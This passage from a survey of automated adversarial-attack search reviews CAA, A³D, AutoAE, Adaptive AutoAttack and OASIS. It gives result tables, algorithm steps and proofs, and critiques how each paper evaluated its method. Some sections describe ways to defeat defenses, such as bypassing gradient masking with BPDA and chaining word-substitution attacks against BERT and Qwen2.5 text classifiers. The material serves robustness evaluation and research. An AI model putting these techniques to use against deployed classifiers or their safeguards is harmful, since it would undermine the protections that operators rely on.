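In the table, NSGA-II clearly beats the two more elaborate methods, Bayesian optimization and reinforcement learning. The comparison with random search is uneven because random search had only 8 hours. At the same pace, it would have tried about 900 policies in three days. Random search and reinforcement learning both returned policies weaker than a single attack from the pool, MultiTargeted with 100 steps, which leaves 50.12% accuracy on the same model. Bayesian optimization barely improved on that attack.

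### The policies found

For the ℓ∞ threat model, NSGA-II found these policies on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network:

| Length | Attacks in order, with steps (magnitude 8/255 unless stated) | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MultiTargeted 100 | 900 |
| 2 | MultiTargeted 50, CW 100 | 550 |
| 3 | MultiTargeted 50, MultiTargeted 25, CW 125 | 800 |
| 5 | MultiTargeted 50, MultiTargeted 25, CW 100 (6/255), PGD 25 (2/255), FGSM 1 (1/255) | 801 |

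In the last column, each MultiTargeted step counts as nine gradients, which reproduces the published figures of 900 and 800. Robust accuracy fell as policies got longer, though length mattered least for ℓ2. The policy of length five needs almost the same amount of computation as the one of length three because its extra attacks are short. Their magnitudes are also small, so they can only slightly change an image that the earlier attacks have already perturbed.

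The attacks in the length-three policy differ mainly in their targets. MultiTargeted aims at nine classes in turn, while CW aims at whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. Mao and colleagues attribute the policy's success to diversity, arguing that CW complements attacks that use cross-entropy because it compares raw scores. But the policy contains no cross-entropy attack, and by their own definition MultiTargeted also compares raw scores.

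For ℓ2, the search returned 100 steps of MultiTargeted, then 125 steps of PGD, then 1,000 steps of DDN, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

### Results against AutoAttack

Mao and colleagues tested CAA in two ways. They searched once on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and reused that policy on other defenses, and they also ran a new search on each defense. These are the robust accuracies at ε = 8/255:

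| CIFAR-10 defense | AutoAttack | Reused policy | Policy searched on this defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.25% | 49.18% | 49.18% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 51.28% | 51.19% | 51.10% |
| Pre-training on other data | 54.92% | 54.82% | 54.69% |
| MMA, which trains for larger margins | 41.44% | 40.87% | 40.69% |
| JEM, an energy-based classifier | 8.15% | 7.47% | 7.28% |
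| PCL, which separates classes in the hidden layers | 0.28% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Extra unlabeled training data | 59.53% | 59.45% | 59.38% |

CAA gave the lower figure on every defense, but usually by very little. On the first defense, the difference was seven images out of 10,000. A later table by Liu and colleagues lists both scores for nine CIFAR-10 defenses on the RobustBench leaderboard, with policies searched separately for each defense. CAA scored 0.01 to 0.15 points lower on six, the same on two and 0.01 points higher on one.

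The gains were larger on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, the reused policy reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy to 38.30%, compared with 40.03% for AutoAttack. On a second defense, the figures were 19.41% and 21.54%. Mao and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger images and greater number of classes leave more room for a good strategy. They describe an evaluation on 1,000 images, but a single pass over 1,000 images can't produce an accuracy such as 40.03%, so the exact set-up is unclear. For ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, the gains were 0.2 and 1.1 points.

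An independent rerun on CIFAR-10 found no general advantage over AutoAttack. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design*, tested the published ℓ∞ policy on 500 images and six defenses. Against five defenses, the policy was slightly weaker than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy 0.2 to 1.0 points higher, a difference of one to five images. Against the sixth, it was clearly stronger, reducing accuracy to 3.8%, compared with 6.0% for AutoAttack. Sun and colleagues were promoting their own search method, but this comparison doesn't involve it.

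CAA has a better claim to needing little compute. The advertised sixfold speed-up compares AutoAttack's 4,850 gradient evaluations with the reused policy's 800, and it leaves out the search. It doesn't apply to the policies in the last column of the table. Each of those required a search, and Mao and colleagues don't report how much compute they take to run.

CAA's most dramatic result came from a contest in which a classifier has to tell birds from bicycles, with no fixed limit on pixel changes. The attack pool contained 17 image corruptions such as blur, a search over rotations and shifts, and SPSA. The two leading defenses kept close to 100% accuracy against each of these attacks separately, but composing the attacks brought both down to around zero. One of the policies adds fog twice and then runs 100 steps of SPSA.

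Combining these changes also enlarges the threat model, so we can't credit the drop to the search alone. The contest requires images that people can still identify without doubt. Mao and colleagues show examples they consider clear but report no test with human judges.

### Searching on the target or reusing a policy

On the seven CIFAR-10 defenses, a new search lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 points more than reusing the policy. Mao and colleagues got similar results when they reused the policy on three other network architectures and three other datasets. The reused policy left accuracy 0.19 to 0.45 points lower than AutoAttack did, and a new search lowered it by at most another 0.17 points. For the DenseNet architecture, the new search found the same policy. These small gains make it hard to justify a search on the target for models of this kind, which all used adversarial training.

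A new search can also produce a weaker policy than the published one. The search code was not public, so Sun and colleagues reimplemented it, with policies of up to four attacks, and ran it on each of their six defenses. The new policies were stronger than the published one on three defenses and weaker on the other three. On a defense called Interpolation, which modifies adversarial training, accuracy was 44.0% under the new policy and 36.4% under the published one. Relying on the new search alone would have overestimated this defense's robustness by at least 7.6 points.

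Reusing a policy still requires access to the target's gradients. An attacker without it can attack a substitute model and hope that the resulting images also fool the target. Mao and colleagues ran a separate search for this, scoring each policy by the target's accuracy on the images. The policies it found look quite different. Most start with FGSM at 2/255 or 3/255 and continue with MI, and none uses MultiTargeted. Attacks that are strong on one model may fit that model too closely to work on others. The searched policies beat a searched ensemble by at most 0.6 points, and the ensemble was better for one of the six pairs of models.

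### Whether the order matters

CAA is based on the idea that an early attack moves the image to a better starting point for the next one. To test this, Mao and colleagues also searched for an ensemble. The resulting ensemble of MultiTargeted, PGD and CW left the adversarially trained network with 49.58% accuracy, compared with 49.18% for the sequence. Both used 800 gradient evaluations.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The sequence's score also counts successes among the intermediate outputs, so it is partly an ensemble score. The attacks also differ, since the sequence has a second MultiTargeted run where the ensemble has PGD. Running each of the sequence's three attacks from the original image would have isolated the effect of chaining, but Mao and colleagues don't report that experiment.

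Sun and colleagues come closer to an answer because their program also chooses each attack's loss and starting point, which can be the original image or the output of any earlier attack. Across eight CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ limits, it found three pure sequences, two pure ensembles and three mixtures. On the standard adversarially trained network, the best attack ran 100 steps of MultiTargeted and then FGSM from the original image, with no chaining. It left 50.6% accuracy, while CAA's published policy left 51.0%. Chaining seems to help on some models and not on others. MultiTargeted appears in seven of the eight attacks.

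Their search was also about ten times faster than CAA's on the same machine. It ran early candidates on only 36 images, then tested a few of the best on the whole set. To choose the 36, the program sorted all images by the model's loss and picked them at even intervals, so the sample included both easy and hard ones. The search combined NSGA-II with local search, which repeatedly changes one element of a good policy and keeps any improvement.

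### A³D: attack search as a platform

The same group built these ideas into a software platform, *A³D* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022), which combines a search for attacks with a search for network architectures that resist them. The attack search offers five methods. The two added here are particle swarm optimization, which moves candidates toward the best ones found so far, and differential evolution, which builds new candidates from differences between existing ones.

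Composite Adversarial Attacks ran each search on a single adversarially trained network and reused the resulting attack sequence on other defenses to save computation. The table gives robust accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 50 steps of CW for comparison. Feature Scatter and Interpolation are both modified forms of adversarial training.

| Attack | Network used for the search | Feature Scatter | Interpolation | Search time (GPU-days) |
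|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, 50 steps | 53.4% | 50.6% | 62.0% | – |
| Random search | 53.0% | 54.4% | 68.4% | 0.06 |
| Differential evolution | 50.8% | 38.4% | 36.6% | 0.15 |
| Particle swarm | 52.2% | 49.6% | 63.0% | 0.24 |
| Local search | 53.4% | 53.4% | 64.8% | 0.30 |
| NSGA-II | 52.0% | 56.2% | 65.8% | 0.97 |

On the network used for the search, every searched attack at least matched plain CW. On Interpolation, four of the five were weaker than CW, and the attack found by NSGA-II was almost 30 points weaker than the one found by differential evolution. Small differences on the search network are therefore weak evidence of how an attack will do elsewhere. Mao and colleagues had warned that a policy is not guaranteed to transfer across defenses, and recommended a pool of strong and varied attacks to make transfer more likely.

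The ranking of the search methods also differs from CAA's. Differential evolution found the strongest ℓ∞ attack in under four hours, while NSGA-II took almost a day and found a weaker one. But NSGA-II was also minimizing the attack's running time, and its attack ran in about a third of the time. The searches were also short, with 20 candidates and five rounds.

The A³D comparison doesn't include AutoAttack. In the group's other paper, with an almost identical limit and the same number of images, AutoAttack left these three models with accuracies of 50.8%, 37.2% and 35.4%. The attack found by differential evolution comes within 1.2 percentage points of each of these figures.

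The platform's architecture search can test each candidate network with a searched attack instead of FGSM. Random search found a network with 41.6% accuracy under the searched attack when it tested candidates with FGSM, and one with 49.4% when it tested them with the searched attack. The second network was less accurate on unaltered images, at 83.0% compared with 88.6% for the first.

### OASIS: chains of text attacks

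Searches of this kind have since spread beyond image classifiers. *WMAttack* (2026) searches for the attack, magnitude and number of steps to use in testing agents that act using a learned model of their environment. Its pool includes three of AutoAttack's four attacks.

The closest successor to CAA is *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, August 2026), a system for text classifiers. *OASIS* assumes that the attacker sees only the classifier's label, not its probabilities or gradients. Attacks in this setting replace words until the label changes. An attack may use up to 1,000 queries per text and change up to 10% of the words, and the altered text must have a similarity score of at least 0.9 to the original.

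Chen and colleagues take seven published attacks and search for the best ordered chain of three. They search once, using 100 movie reviews and a local copy of the language model BERT, and then reuse the chain everywhere. The search algorithm, NSGA-II, looks for chains that change many labels while replacing few words. A standard selection rule called TOPSIS then picks the chain on the resulting Pareto front that is relatively close to the best values on both measures and far from the worst.

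Despite the name, an OASIS chain is an ensemble in the sense used for image attacks. Each attack starts from the original text, and the chain stops at the first success. A shared query budget links the attacks, so a later attack gets only the queries that earlier ones left over.

The search space is also small, with only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible chains. The genetic search starts with 30 candidates and produces 30 offspring in each of ten generations, for up to 330 evaluations. Trying every chain once could therefore have taken fewer evaluations, though Chen and colleagues call an exhaustive search impractical.

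They tested the chain on five classifiers, including two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, and four datasets. It had a higher success rate than the seven single attacks and two hand-built combinations on all 20 pairs of classifier and dataset. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.3 to 7.9 percentage points, with a median of about two. On short movie reviews, for example, it changed the label of 52.3% of the texts that a small convolutional network had classified correctly, compared with 36.5% for the best single attack and 48.2% for one of the hand-built combinations.

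Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the attacks succeeding on different texts. They also built a chain from the three attacks that were strongest alone, which tend to succeed on the same texts. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on questions from Yahoo, this chain reached 49.5%, compared with 56.5% for the searched one. Both chains begin with HQAAttack, which reached 55.8% by itself, so the searched chain gained only 0.7 points over HQAAttack alone. The 49.5% is hard to explain, because a chain that starts with HQAAttack and the full budget should do at least as well as HQAAttack alone.

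Order can still matter a lot when attacks share a query budget. When Chen and colleagues optimized only for success rate, the best chain on the local data ran VIWHard first and HQAAttack second. On the Yahoo questions, that chain changed only 27.3% of the labels, less than half of what HQAAttack achieved alone, probably because VIWHard had used up most of the queries.

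## AutoAE: building an ensemble by gain per step

AutoAE, by Liu and colleagues, also uses a program to choose attacks, but it builds an ensemble instead of a sequence. CAA has to run every candidate sequence on the model. The attacks in an ensemble don't affect each other, so AutoAE can run each candidate attack once, record which images it breaks, and work out the success rate of any ensemble from those records. Liu and colleagues' code has one script for recording the results and another for building the ensemble.

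### The greedy algorithm

The user supplies a classifier, a set of labeled images that it classifies correctly, a pool of attacks and a cap on the total number of steps. Each entry in the ensemble is an attack with a number of steps, so 50 steps and 100 steps of the same attack are different entries. The success rate S of an ensemble is the share of images that at least one of its entries breaks. AutoAE then works as follows:

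1. Start with an empty ensemble.
2. For every possible entry, divide the increase in S that it would bring by its number of steps.
3. Pick the entry with the highest ratio. In a tie, pick the one with the fewest steps.
4. If this entry would not raise S, or would take the total past the cap, stop. Otherwise add it and go back to step 2.
5. At the end, remove any entry if the ensemble also contains a longer run of the same attack.

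Suppose there are ten images and three possible entries. P takes 25 steps and breaks images 1 to 4. Q takes 50 steps and breaks images 1 to 6. R takes 100 steps and breaks images 3, 7, 8 and 9.

| Round | P (25 steps) | Q (50 steps) | R (100 steps) | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 new images, 0.16 per step | 6 new images, 0.12 per step | 4 new images, 0.04 per step | P |
| 2 | – | 2 new images, 0.04 per step | 3 new images, 0.03 per step | Q |
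| 3 | – | – | 3 new images, 0.03 per step | R |

The ensemble now breaks nine images in 175 steps. No attack in the pool breaks image 10, so the algorithm stops. Q and R alone would have broken the same nine images in 150 steps. AutoAE picked P first because P had the best ratio at the start, and AutoAE never reconsiders a pick. The clean-up removes P only if P and Q are the same attack with different numbers of steps.

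The clean-up also assumes that a longer run breaks every image that a shorter run breaks. This may not always hold for Auto-PGD, because its step-size schedule depends on the planned number of steps.

### Diminishing returns

AutoAE's guarantees depend on two properties of the success rate. The first is monotonicity, which means that adding an entry to the ensemble never lowers the rate. The success rate is monotone because an image counts as broken if any entry breaks it.

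The success rate is also submodular, which is the mathematical term for diminishing returns. If ensemble F contains every entry of ensemble E, then any further entry a adds at most as much to F as to E:

S(F + a) − S(F) ≤ S(E + a) − S(E)

To prove this, take any image that a adds to F's successes. Then a breaks the image and no entry of F does. Every entry of E is also in F, so no entry of E breaks the image either, and a adds it to E's successes too. So a adds at least as large a share of images to E as to F. In the example, R adds four images to an empty ensemble but only three after P, because P already breaks image 3.

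### How close greedy comes to the best ensemble

Finding the best ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large pool. Even if all entries take the same number of steps, the task is still the standard hard problem of choosing a few sets that together cover as many images as possible.

Streeter and Golovin, in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* (2008), proved that greedy selection comes within a constant factor of the best selection. They were dividing computing time among programs that solve logic problems. In AutoAE, attacks replace the programs and images replace the problems.

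If the greedy ensemble uses T steps before any clean-up, it breaks at least 1 − 1/e times (about 63%) as many images as the best ensemble of at most T steps. To see why, let S* be the success rate of that best ensemble and Δ the amount by which the greedy ensemble still falls short of it.

1. Adding the whole best ensemble to the current one would raise the success rate by at least Δ and take at most T steps. That is a gain of at least Δ/T per step.
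2. By submodularity, the entries of the best ensemble gain at least as much in total if each is added to the current ensemble separately. At least one of them therefore has a ratio of Δ/T or more.
3. Greedy picks the highest ratio, so a pick with t steps gains at least t · Δ/T. This gives

new gap ≤ Δ · (1 − t/T) ≤ Δ · e^(−t/T)

The gap starts at S*. Multiplying it by these factors for all picks, whose steps add up to T, leaves a gap of at most S*/e. In the example, the best ensemble of 175 steps breaks nine images, so greedy is guaranteed to break at least six, and it breaks all nine.

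The other guarantee is that if the entries run in the order AutoAE picked them, the average number of steps until an image breaks is at most four times the smallest possible. In the example, if an image breaks only when an entry finishes, four images break at step 25, two at step 75 and three at step 175, for an average of 86 steps. Running Q and then R gives an average of 83.

The factor of four is the product of two factors of two. Suppose a share u of the images is still unbroken, and the next pick breaks new images at a rate of r per step. By submodularity, no ensemble can break more than the share broken so far plus r for each step it runs. So after u/(2r) steps, even the best ensemble has left at least u/2 unbroken. Streeter and Golovin add up these lower bounds over all picks, and the total is a quarter of greedy's average. They also show that guaranteeing a better factor than four,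 or more than 63%, is NP-hard in general.

Liu and colleagues define the average over all images and assume no cap. If no attack breaks an image, the average is infinite for every ensemble and the guarantee is uninformative. The guarantee still applies if the average covers only the images that the pool can break, because leaving out the others doesn't change what the greedy algorithm picks.

### Limits of the guarantees

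Both guarantees are loose compared with the differences between attacks. If the best ensemble breaks 50% of the images, the 63% guarantee allows the greedy one to break as few as 32%, whereas AutoAttack and CAA usually differ by a few hundredths of a point.

The guarantee on success also compares ensembles at the number of steps AutoAE's ensemble uses, which can be far below the cap. Suppose the cap is 1,000 steps and, out of 1,000 images, a one-step attack breaks one and a 1,000-step attack breaks 900 others. The one-step attack breaks more images per step (1 against 0.9), so AutoAE picks it first. The longer attack no longer fits under the cap, so AutoAE stops with one broken image. The guarantee still holds because no ensemble does better in a single step.

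The theorems also do not cover attacks outside the pool, images other than those used for construction, or other defenses. An ensemble that is optimal for one model could be poor for another. Experiments are needed to test whether AutoAE's ensembles work on new images and defenses.

### The two ensembles

Liu and colleagues used a pool of 11 attacks. Ten are ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions of five attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR, FAB, MultiTargeted and Carlini–Wagner (CW). The eleventh is DDN, which works only for ℓ2. Each attack could run for one of eight step counts, with a single restart, and the ensemble could take at most 1,000 steps in total.

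AutoAE built one ensemble for the ℓ∞ norm and one for the ℓ2 norm, each using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and an adversarially trained model. Both models were deliberately chosen to be old. The ℓ∞ model ranked 49th on its RobustBench leaderboard and the ℓ2 model ranked 14th. If the ensembles also worked on newer defenses, evaluators would not have to build a new ensemble for each defense.

| Threat model | Entries after clean-up | Total steps |
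|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy 32, FAB 63, Auto-PGD with DLR 160, MultiTargeted 378 | 633 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy 32, DDN 625, Auto-PGD with DLR 32, MultiTargeted 63 | 752 |

The published details of the ℓ2 ensemble are slightly inconsistent. The paper's text mentions three attacks but its figure lists four, and 625 is not one of the step counts the appendix gives for DDN.

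The totals may also understate the computation a run needs. Liu and colleagues treat a step as one gradient evaluation. If MultiTargeted's 378 steps are for each of nine classes, that attack alone needs 3,402 evaluations, compared with 4,850 for all of AutoAttack.

Liu and colleagues take the mix of cross-entropy, DLR and MultiTargeted losses as a sign that AutoAE favors diverse losses. *MOS-Attack* (2025) also uses diverse losses but optimizes several of them together in a single attack.

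With a pool this small, greedy selection was not really necessary. Each of the five ℓ∞ attacks can be absent or have one of eight step counts, which gives 9⁵ = 59,049 possible ensembles, and the six ℓ2 attacks give 9⁶ = 531,441. A program could have used the recorded results to check them all and find the best ensemble under the cap. Greedy selection matters more for larger pools.

Building the ensembles took about half as many GPU hours as CAA's search. Nearly all of that time went into recording the attacks' results, so adding a new attack to the pool only requires running that attack.

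### Transfer to 45 defenses

Liu and colleagues then ran the two ensembles, without changing anything but ε, on 45 defenses from the RobustBench leaderboards of January 2022. They used all 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the leaderboard's 5,000 for ImageNet. One of the 45 is the model used to build the ℓ2 ensemble, so 44 were new. These are some of the robust accuracies, with the defenses numbered by their place on the leaderboard:

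| Defense | AutoAttack | CAA | Lowest known before | AutoAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, no. 1 | 66.58% | – | 66.56% | 66.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, no. 2 | 65.88% | 65.87% | 65.87% | 65.83% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, no. 6 | 62.80% | 62.77% | 62.76% | 62.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, no. 12 | 59.64% | – | 59.64% | 59.18% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, no. 10 | 74.50% | 74.50% | 74.50% | 74.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, no. 15 | 67.68% | – | 67.68% | 64.40% |
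| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, no. 1 | 36.88% | – | 36.88% | 36.86% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, no. 1 | 38.14% | – | 38.14% | 37.96% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, no. 4 | 26.24% | – | 26.24% | 24.80% |

AutoAE was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 45 defenses. It gave a lower robust accuracy than any earlier evaluation on 29, equaled the lowest known figure on 14, and fell slightly short of it on two. But 22 of the 29 improvements were smaller than 0.1 points, and their median was 0.04. For ℓ2, 11 of the 15 figures didn't change.

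On the 13 defenses with available CAA results, AutoAE lowered accuracy more than CAA on nine, equally on three and less on one, with no difference larger than 0.09 points. AutoAE's advantage over CAA is therefore mainly convenience. It takes less computation to build and has fewer settings to choose. It also used the same ensemble for all defenses with the same norm, while CAA had searched separately for each defense.

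The differences were larger when Liu and colleagues created adversarial images on one CIFAR-10 model and tested them on another. In all six pairings of three models, accuracy was lowest on AutoAE's images: 1.1 to 1.6 points lower than on AutoAttack's and 2.4 to 5.3 points lower than on CAA's.

### What a few hundredths of a point are worth

On CIFAR-10, a gain of 0.04 points means that AutoAE broke four more of the 10,000 test images than the earlier attack did. It therefore found adversarial examples for at least four images on which the earlier attack had failed, which tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy for this test set.

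It is very weak evidence of how the model would do on other images. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 60%, the standard error from the choice of images is about half a point. Liu and colleagues also ran the ℓ∞ ensemble on all 50,000 ImageNet test images. The robust accuracies of the five models differed from those on the 5,000-image subset by 0.15 to 0.45 points, more than most of the gains over earlier attacks.

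The gains hardly affect the rankings either. If AutoAE's figures replaced AutoAttack's for the 45 defenses, only two pairs would swap places, the 12th and 13th CIFAR-10 models and the fourth and fifth ImageNet models. The fourth ImageNet model is also behind the fifth on the full set of 50,000 images.

The ensemble helped most consistently on ImageNet, with gains of 0.18 to 1.44 points on all five models. CAA's clearest improvement over AutoAttack was also on ImageNet. Results from these two separate searches suggest that AutoAttack, with its fixed budget, misses more adversarial examples on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

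Two of AutoAE's results are much larger and need checking. One is the 3.28-point drop on the 15th ℓ2 model, which Liu and colleagues do not explain. No other ℓ2 figure changed by more than 0.04 points.

The other comes from an ensemble that they built specifically for the top CIFAR-10 defense. They report that it reduced robust accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% for the general ensemble, and suggest that AutoAE could do even better if built on stronger defenses. The 46.3% figure seems more likely to be an error. The new ensemble has 128 steps of MultiTargeted, 160 of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 250 of CW and 126 of FAB. The general ensemble includes all of these attacks except CW, and runs MultiTargeted for longer. CW and the extra steps of Auto-PGD and FAB would therefore have to break about 2,000 images that the general ensemble missed. RobustBench gave this defense 66.58%, and in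 2026 it still lists that figure for the best model of early 2021.

### No black-box attack in the pool

The pool leaves out Square Attack, so gradient masking can cause any attack AutoAE chooses to fail. The omission did little harm on the 45 defenses because RobustBench's rules exclude most models with unusable gradients, but it would matter on a defense like k-winners-take-all.

Adding Square Attack to the pool might not be enough, because it contributes so little on adversarially trained models that a greedy search on one of them would probably never pick it. The model used for construction must have the weakness that the ensemble is supposed to detect. Liu and colleagues similarly acknowledge that AutoAE may perform poorly if the attacks in the pool are too similar or the defense is too weak to tell good ensembles from bad ones.

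### Building on many models

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) also builds ensembles greedily, but it uses 17 models instead of one and keeps another 13 for testing. Its attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model, as FAB does. The ensemble records the smallest distance any of its attacks found for each image, so a single run gives the robust accuracy at every ε.

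AutoAE maximizes an index, averaged over the 17 models, of how close the ensemble's curve of robust accuracy against ε comes to the curve of the entire pool. The index is 0 for an empty ensemble and 1 for the whole pool at full length. At each step, the algorithm chooses the change with the largest gain in this index per added query, where a query is one forward or backward pass.

The algorithm can also extend an attack already in the ensemble, counting only the extra queries. If P and Q in the ten-image example are shorter and longer runs of the same attack, this avoids the waste. Extending P to Q would take 25 more steps for two more images, and adding R would bring the total to 150 steps instead of 175. AutoAE reaches 150 steps only through its clean-up, and its ratio counts all 50 steps for Q.

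Scionis and colleagues don't claim a guarantee like AutoAE's. Their index also has diminishing returns, but the proof of the 63% guarantee assumes that any entry of the best ensemble is available at every pick. Their algorithm can add a restart of an attack only after it has added the basic version of that attack.

The ensembles carried over well to new models. Their average index on the 13 test models was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the 17 construction models. At the usual single value of ε, the ℓ2 ensemble with 12,000 queries per image was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 test models and left robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. The largest gains, 3.9 to 4.8 points, came on three ImageNet models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ∞ ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models and left robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average, even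 though AutoAttack used at most 6,691 queries per image on these models.

For a standard ℓ∞ test, AutoAttack needed less computation and was slightly stronger. The comparison somewhat favors AutoAttack, because Scionis and colleagues optimized their ensembles for the whole curve. By that measure, the ℓ∞ ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the 13 models.

Monotonicity also lets an evaluator stop early. Scionis and colleagues provide ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each extending the one before. Further queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new defense already looks worse after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, the evaluator can reject it without running the rest. In one of their examples, this saved two thirds of the queries. Their pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that it doesn't reliably evaluate defenses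 with masked gradients.

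## Adaptive AutoAttack: searching losses, attacks and changes to the network

CAA and AutoAE choose from a pool of ready-made attacks. If none of these attacks exposes a defense's weaknesses, combining them differently is unlikely to help. An expert would then change the attack itself, for example by using another loss or removing the layer that hides the gradients. Adaptive AutoAttack, which Yao and colleagues published in 2021, automates part of this work. It searches over attacks, losses, settings and changes to the network, and runs a new search for each defense.

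A year earlier, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had concluded in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses they studied. Yao and colleagues automate only the trial and error of combining known parts. They call their system A³. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) uses the same abbreviation for a different method, which makes better use of a fixed number of steps.

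### Attacks and losses in the search space

Each candidate consists of an attack and a change to the network. The program checks the resulting image on the original network, so a badly chosen change can make an attack fail but can't produce a false success.

The program can choose from eight attacks:

| Attack | Type | Main settings the search can vary |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one gradient step | up to 10,000 repeats |
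| PGD | gradient steps of fixed size | 20–200 steps, step size, up to 10 repeats |
| Auto-PGD | gradient steps of shrinking size | 20–500 steps, rule for halving the step size, up to 10 repeats |
| FAB | gradient search for the nearest misclassified image | 10–200 steps, up to 10 repeats |
| DeepFool | gradient search for a very small change | loss |
| C&W | gradient search for a very small change | 20–200 iterations, learning rate |
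| NES | gradients estimated from queries | 20–80 steps, 400–4,000 samples per step |
| Square Attack | random search | 1,000–8,000 queries, up to 3 repeats |

For randomized defenses, the search also sets the number of gradients that EOT averages at each step. Yao and colleagues kept attacks that newer ones had superseded, partly because a weak attack sometimes gets past a detector that catches stronger ones.

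Most of the attacks can use any of five loss formulas:

- Cross-entropy.
- Hinge, which is the Carlini–Wagner loss under another name.
- L1, which simply lowers the score of the correct class.
- DLR.
- Logit matching, which tries to give the image the same raw scores as an ordinary image of another class.

Logit matching, which matches the network's raw scores, is an example of feature matching. Many defenses use a property that separates adversarial images from natural ones, and an attack can optimize an adversarial image to match a natural image on that property. The attack could also match the network's internal activations, but the search space includes only logit matching.

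Each loss can be untargeted, targeted at the most probable wrong classes, or the difference between the two. It can use logits or probabilities, except that cross-entropy always uses probabilities. This makes 4 × 3 × 2 + 3 = 27 losses, not counting the choice of how many classes to target. An expert would probably have excluded some of them. For instance, DLR was designed for logits, but the search chose DLR with probabilities as its first attack on two defenses.

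Yao and colleagues define the search space with a formal grammar, which has rules for starting an attack at random, repeating it, limiting its time, and joining it to another. Joined attacks, which they call a sequence, form an attack ensemble, because each attack starts from the original image and the program returns the first success. AutoAttack is one of the ensembles the grammar can express.

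### Changes to the network

The program can remove any layer whose input and output have the same dimensions. It can also apply BPDA to a layer, replacing it on the backward pass with a differentiable substitute: the identity function, a 1×1 convolution, or a small network of two convolutional layers. It trains the convolutional substitutes to imitate the original layer.

The best substitute depends on the defense. Yao and colleagues compared them by running 50 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which left these robust accuracies:

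| Defense | Identity | One-pixel convolution | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2, thermometer encoding | 18.5% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| A3, JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 9.6% | 10.3% | 14.9% |
| C20, the same two layers on an adversarially trained network | 70.5% | 70.8% | 74.1% |
| C21, the same two layers on an energy-based classifier | 84.0% | 84.9% | 86.2% |

The identity function is a poor substitute for thermometer encoding, which turns each color value into a row of bits that looks nothing like the input. It works well for JPEG compression, which barely changes the picture. Trained substitutes did worse than the identity function on JPEG compression, probably because they overfitted to limited data.

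On C21, no substitute helped much while the reverse sigmoid, a layer that distorts the network's outputs to mislead attackers, was still in place. The searched attack succeeded mainly because it removed that layer.

### The search algorithm

The search first fixes the network change and then builds an ensemble of three attacks:

1. Run Auto-PGD with cross-entropy while trying BPDA wherever it applies, then while trying to remove each removable layer. Keep the change that makes this attack strongest.
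2. Set aside every image that the ensemble already breaks, and draw 100 of the remaining images at random.
3. Propose an attack with a loss and settings, run it on the 100 images and record its score. Do this 64 times.
4. Keep the best 16 candidates and run them on 200 images. Keep the best four of these and run them on 400. Add the best one to the ensemble.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the ensemble has three attacks.

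The first step tries every change to the network, but with only one attack. The program then keeps the one it picks, so it can miss a change that helps only with a different loss.

A candidate attack's score is the share of images on which it fools the model, with a small cross-entropy term to break ties. The printed formula subtracts the cross-entropy, which would favor the weaker of two tied attacks, so the minus sign is probably a mistake.

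In step 3, the Tree of Parzen Estimators method proposes the candidates. It divides the trials so far into a good group and a bad group, estimates how common each setting is in each group, and proposes settings that are much more common in the good group. In one search of 100 trials, it tried Auto-PGD 18 times and the slower NES seven times.

Step 4 uses successive halving, which gives more images to fewer and fewer candidates. Here each round keeps a quarter of the candidates and doubles the images, which halves the work:

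| Round | Candidates | Images | Single-image attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Total | | | 11,200 |

Running all 64 candidates on the 10,000 test images would take 640,000 single-image attacks, 57 times as many as the search runs. The saving carries some risk, because the search permanently drops any attack that does badly on the first 100 images.

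### The bound on search time

The user sets a time limit T for each attack on each image. If a candidate exceeds it, the program stops the trial and gives the candidate a score of minus infinity. The limit also makes it possible to bound the search time.

Running the finished ensemble on all 10,000 images can take at most 3 × 10,000 × T = 30,000 T. Finding its three attacks can take at most 3 × 11,200 × T = 33,600 T, plus the time for choosing the network change, which Yao and colleagues treat as negligible. They derive a slightly looser bound that holds for any number of rounds. With k candidates and n images in the first round, finding one attack takes at most

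nkT · (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2nkT.

For three attacks, this is 2 × 3 × 100 × 64 × T = 38,400 T. They round it up to 40,000 T, which is 4/3 of 30,000 T.

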